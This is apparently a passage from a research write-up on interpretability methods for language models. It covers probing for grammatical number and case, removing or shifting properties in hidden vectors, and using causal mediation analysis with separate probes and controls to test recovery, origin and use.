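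A more basic difficulty with grammar is that it isn't clear what removing a property should leave. *LIBERTy* applies LEACE only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can be absent. It treats removal as ill-defined for properties such as gender, where the alternative to one value is another value. A visible noun is likewise singular or plural, and a vector with no grammatical number may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The problem is milder at a mask token, since a gap such as "the ▢ in the drawer" leaves the number open.

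Changing the value avoids this. *MUtE* (2026) derives a removal method that also yields the opposite value for each vector, and its practical version relies on the observation that many properties appear in language models as a constant shift. If number works this way, the vectors for a singular noun and its plural differ by roughly the same amount $\mathbf{d}$ for every noun:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{plural}} \approx \mathbf{h}_{\text{singular}} + \mathbf{d}$$

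Adding $\mathbf{d}$ to the vector for "key" should then make the model predict "are" instead of "is". The experiments in *MUtE* are about reducing bias and generating altered texts, so their success doesn't show that the shift is equally regular for case in Hindi or Finnish.

Whatever the method, researchers need to check that it changed what they meant to change. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses two measures. Completeness is how far the vector has moved towards the intended value, for example from singular to plural. Selectivity is how well other properties, such as tense, have stayed the same. The selectivity measure is based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in a probe's probabilities. If a tense probe's probabilities change from 90% past and 10% present to 70% past and 30% present, the distance is 0.2.

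Researchers make these checks with separate probes. This matters most when they alter a vector step by step until one probe's output changes, because a tiny change may exploit a quirk of that probe without affecting anything the model uses. The checking probes are fixed, meaning they are trained only on unaltered vectors and can't adapt to the intervention. Fixed probes suit a change from singular to plural, where the new vector should look like a normal plural. When the intervention removes a property, researchers also need a probe retrained on the altered vectors, since a fixed one may fail on them even though the property is still there.

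We can learn little from a successful removal about how many dimensions the model uses. Model A stores grammatical number in two places, and a single projection removed both. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes the same point about information on whether a statement is correct. The study estimated the size of the mechanism with distributed alignment search, which looks for a small set of directions whose values researchers can swap between inputs to change the output predictably. In five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model, the effect was strongest with one to five dimensions, and in four of them it weakened when the search used 32. The study didn't test grammatical number, which may need fewer or more dimensions.

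### Combining tests to support each claim

Researchers can show that a property is recoverable from the altered sentences by retraining a probe on them, provided the probe clearly beats the majority baseline. To credit the result to pretraining, they also need to compare it with that of a network trained only on the probing data, such as the character-level LSTM. A low score is harder to interpret, because more training sentences or a different probe might raise it.

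Testing where the information came from requires normal sentences in which the word's own form doesn't reveal the label. Suitable words include English "sheep" for number and Hindi "ghar" ("house") for case. Researchers could compare a probe on the word's normal vector with a probe on its vector when attention to neighbouring words is blocked. If only the first probe predicts the label, the information came from the context. Blocking one neighbour at a time would then help show which word supplied it.

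Use requires a prediction that depends on the property. A suitable pair of sentences is "This sheep ▢ old" and "These sheep ▢ old", where the model should prefer "is" in one and "are" in the other. Researchers can store the vector for "sheep" from the sentence with "these", insert it at the same layer in the sentence with "this", and see whether "are" becomes more likely. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular internal state. The share that passes through the vector for "sheep" is

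$$M = \frac{P_{\text{swapped}} - P_{\text{this}}}{P_{\text{these}} - P_{\text{this}}}$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "are". Suppose it is 3% with "this", 95% with "these" and 26% after the swap. Then $M$ is 23/92, or 25%. The remaining 75% would have to reach the mask some other way, for example through direct attention to "these".

A positive $M$ would support both origin and use, because the two sentences contain the same form "sheep" and differ only in the word before it. As a control, researchers should also insert the vector from a second singular sentence, such as "That sheep ▢ old", which should barely change the prediction. An $M$ near zero would be less conclusive, since it would apply only to that layer and vector, and the model could still be using "these" through other layers or vectors.

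| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Retrained probe on altered sentences | Accuracy clearly above the majority baseline |
| Origin | Probe on a word whose form is ambiguous, with and without attention to its neighbours | Accuracy falls when the neighbours are blocked |
| Use | Swap of the word's vector between two contexts | The model's word predictions change to match the new context, but not after a control swap |
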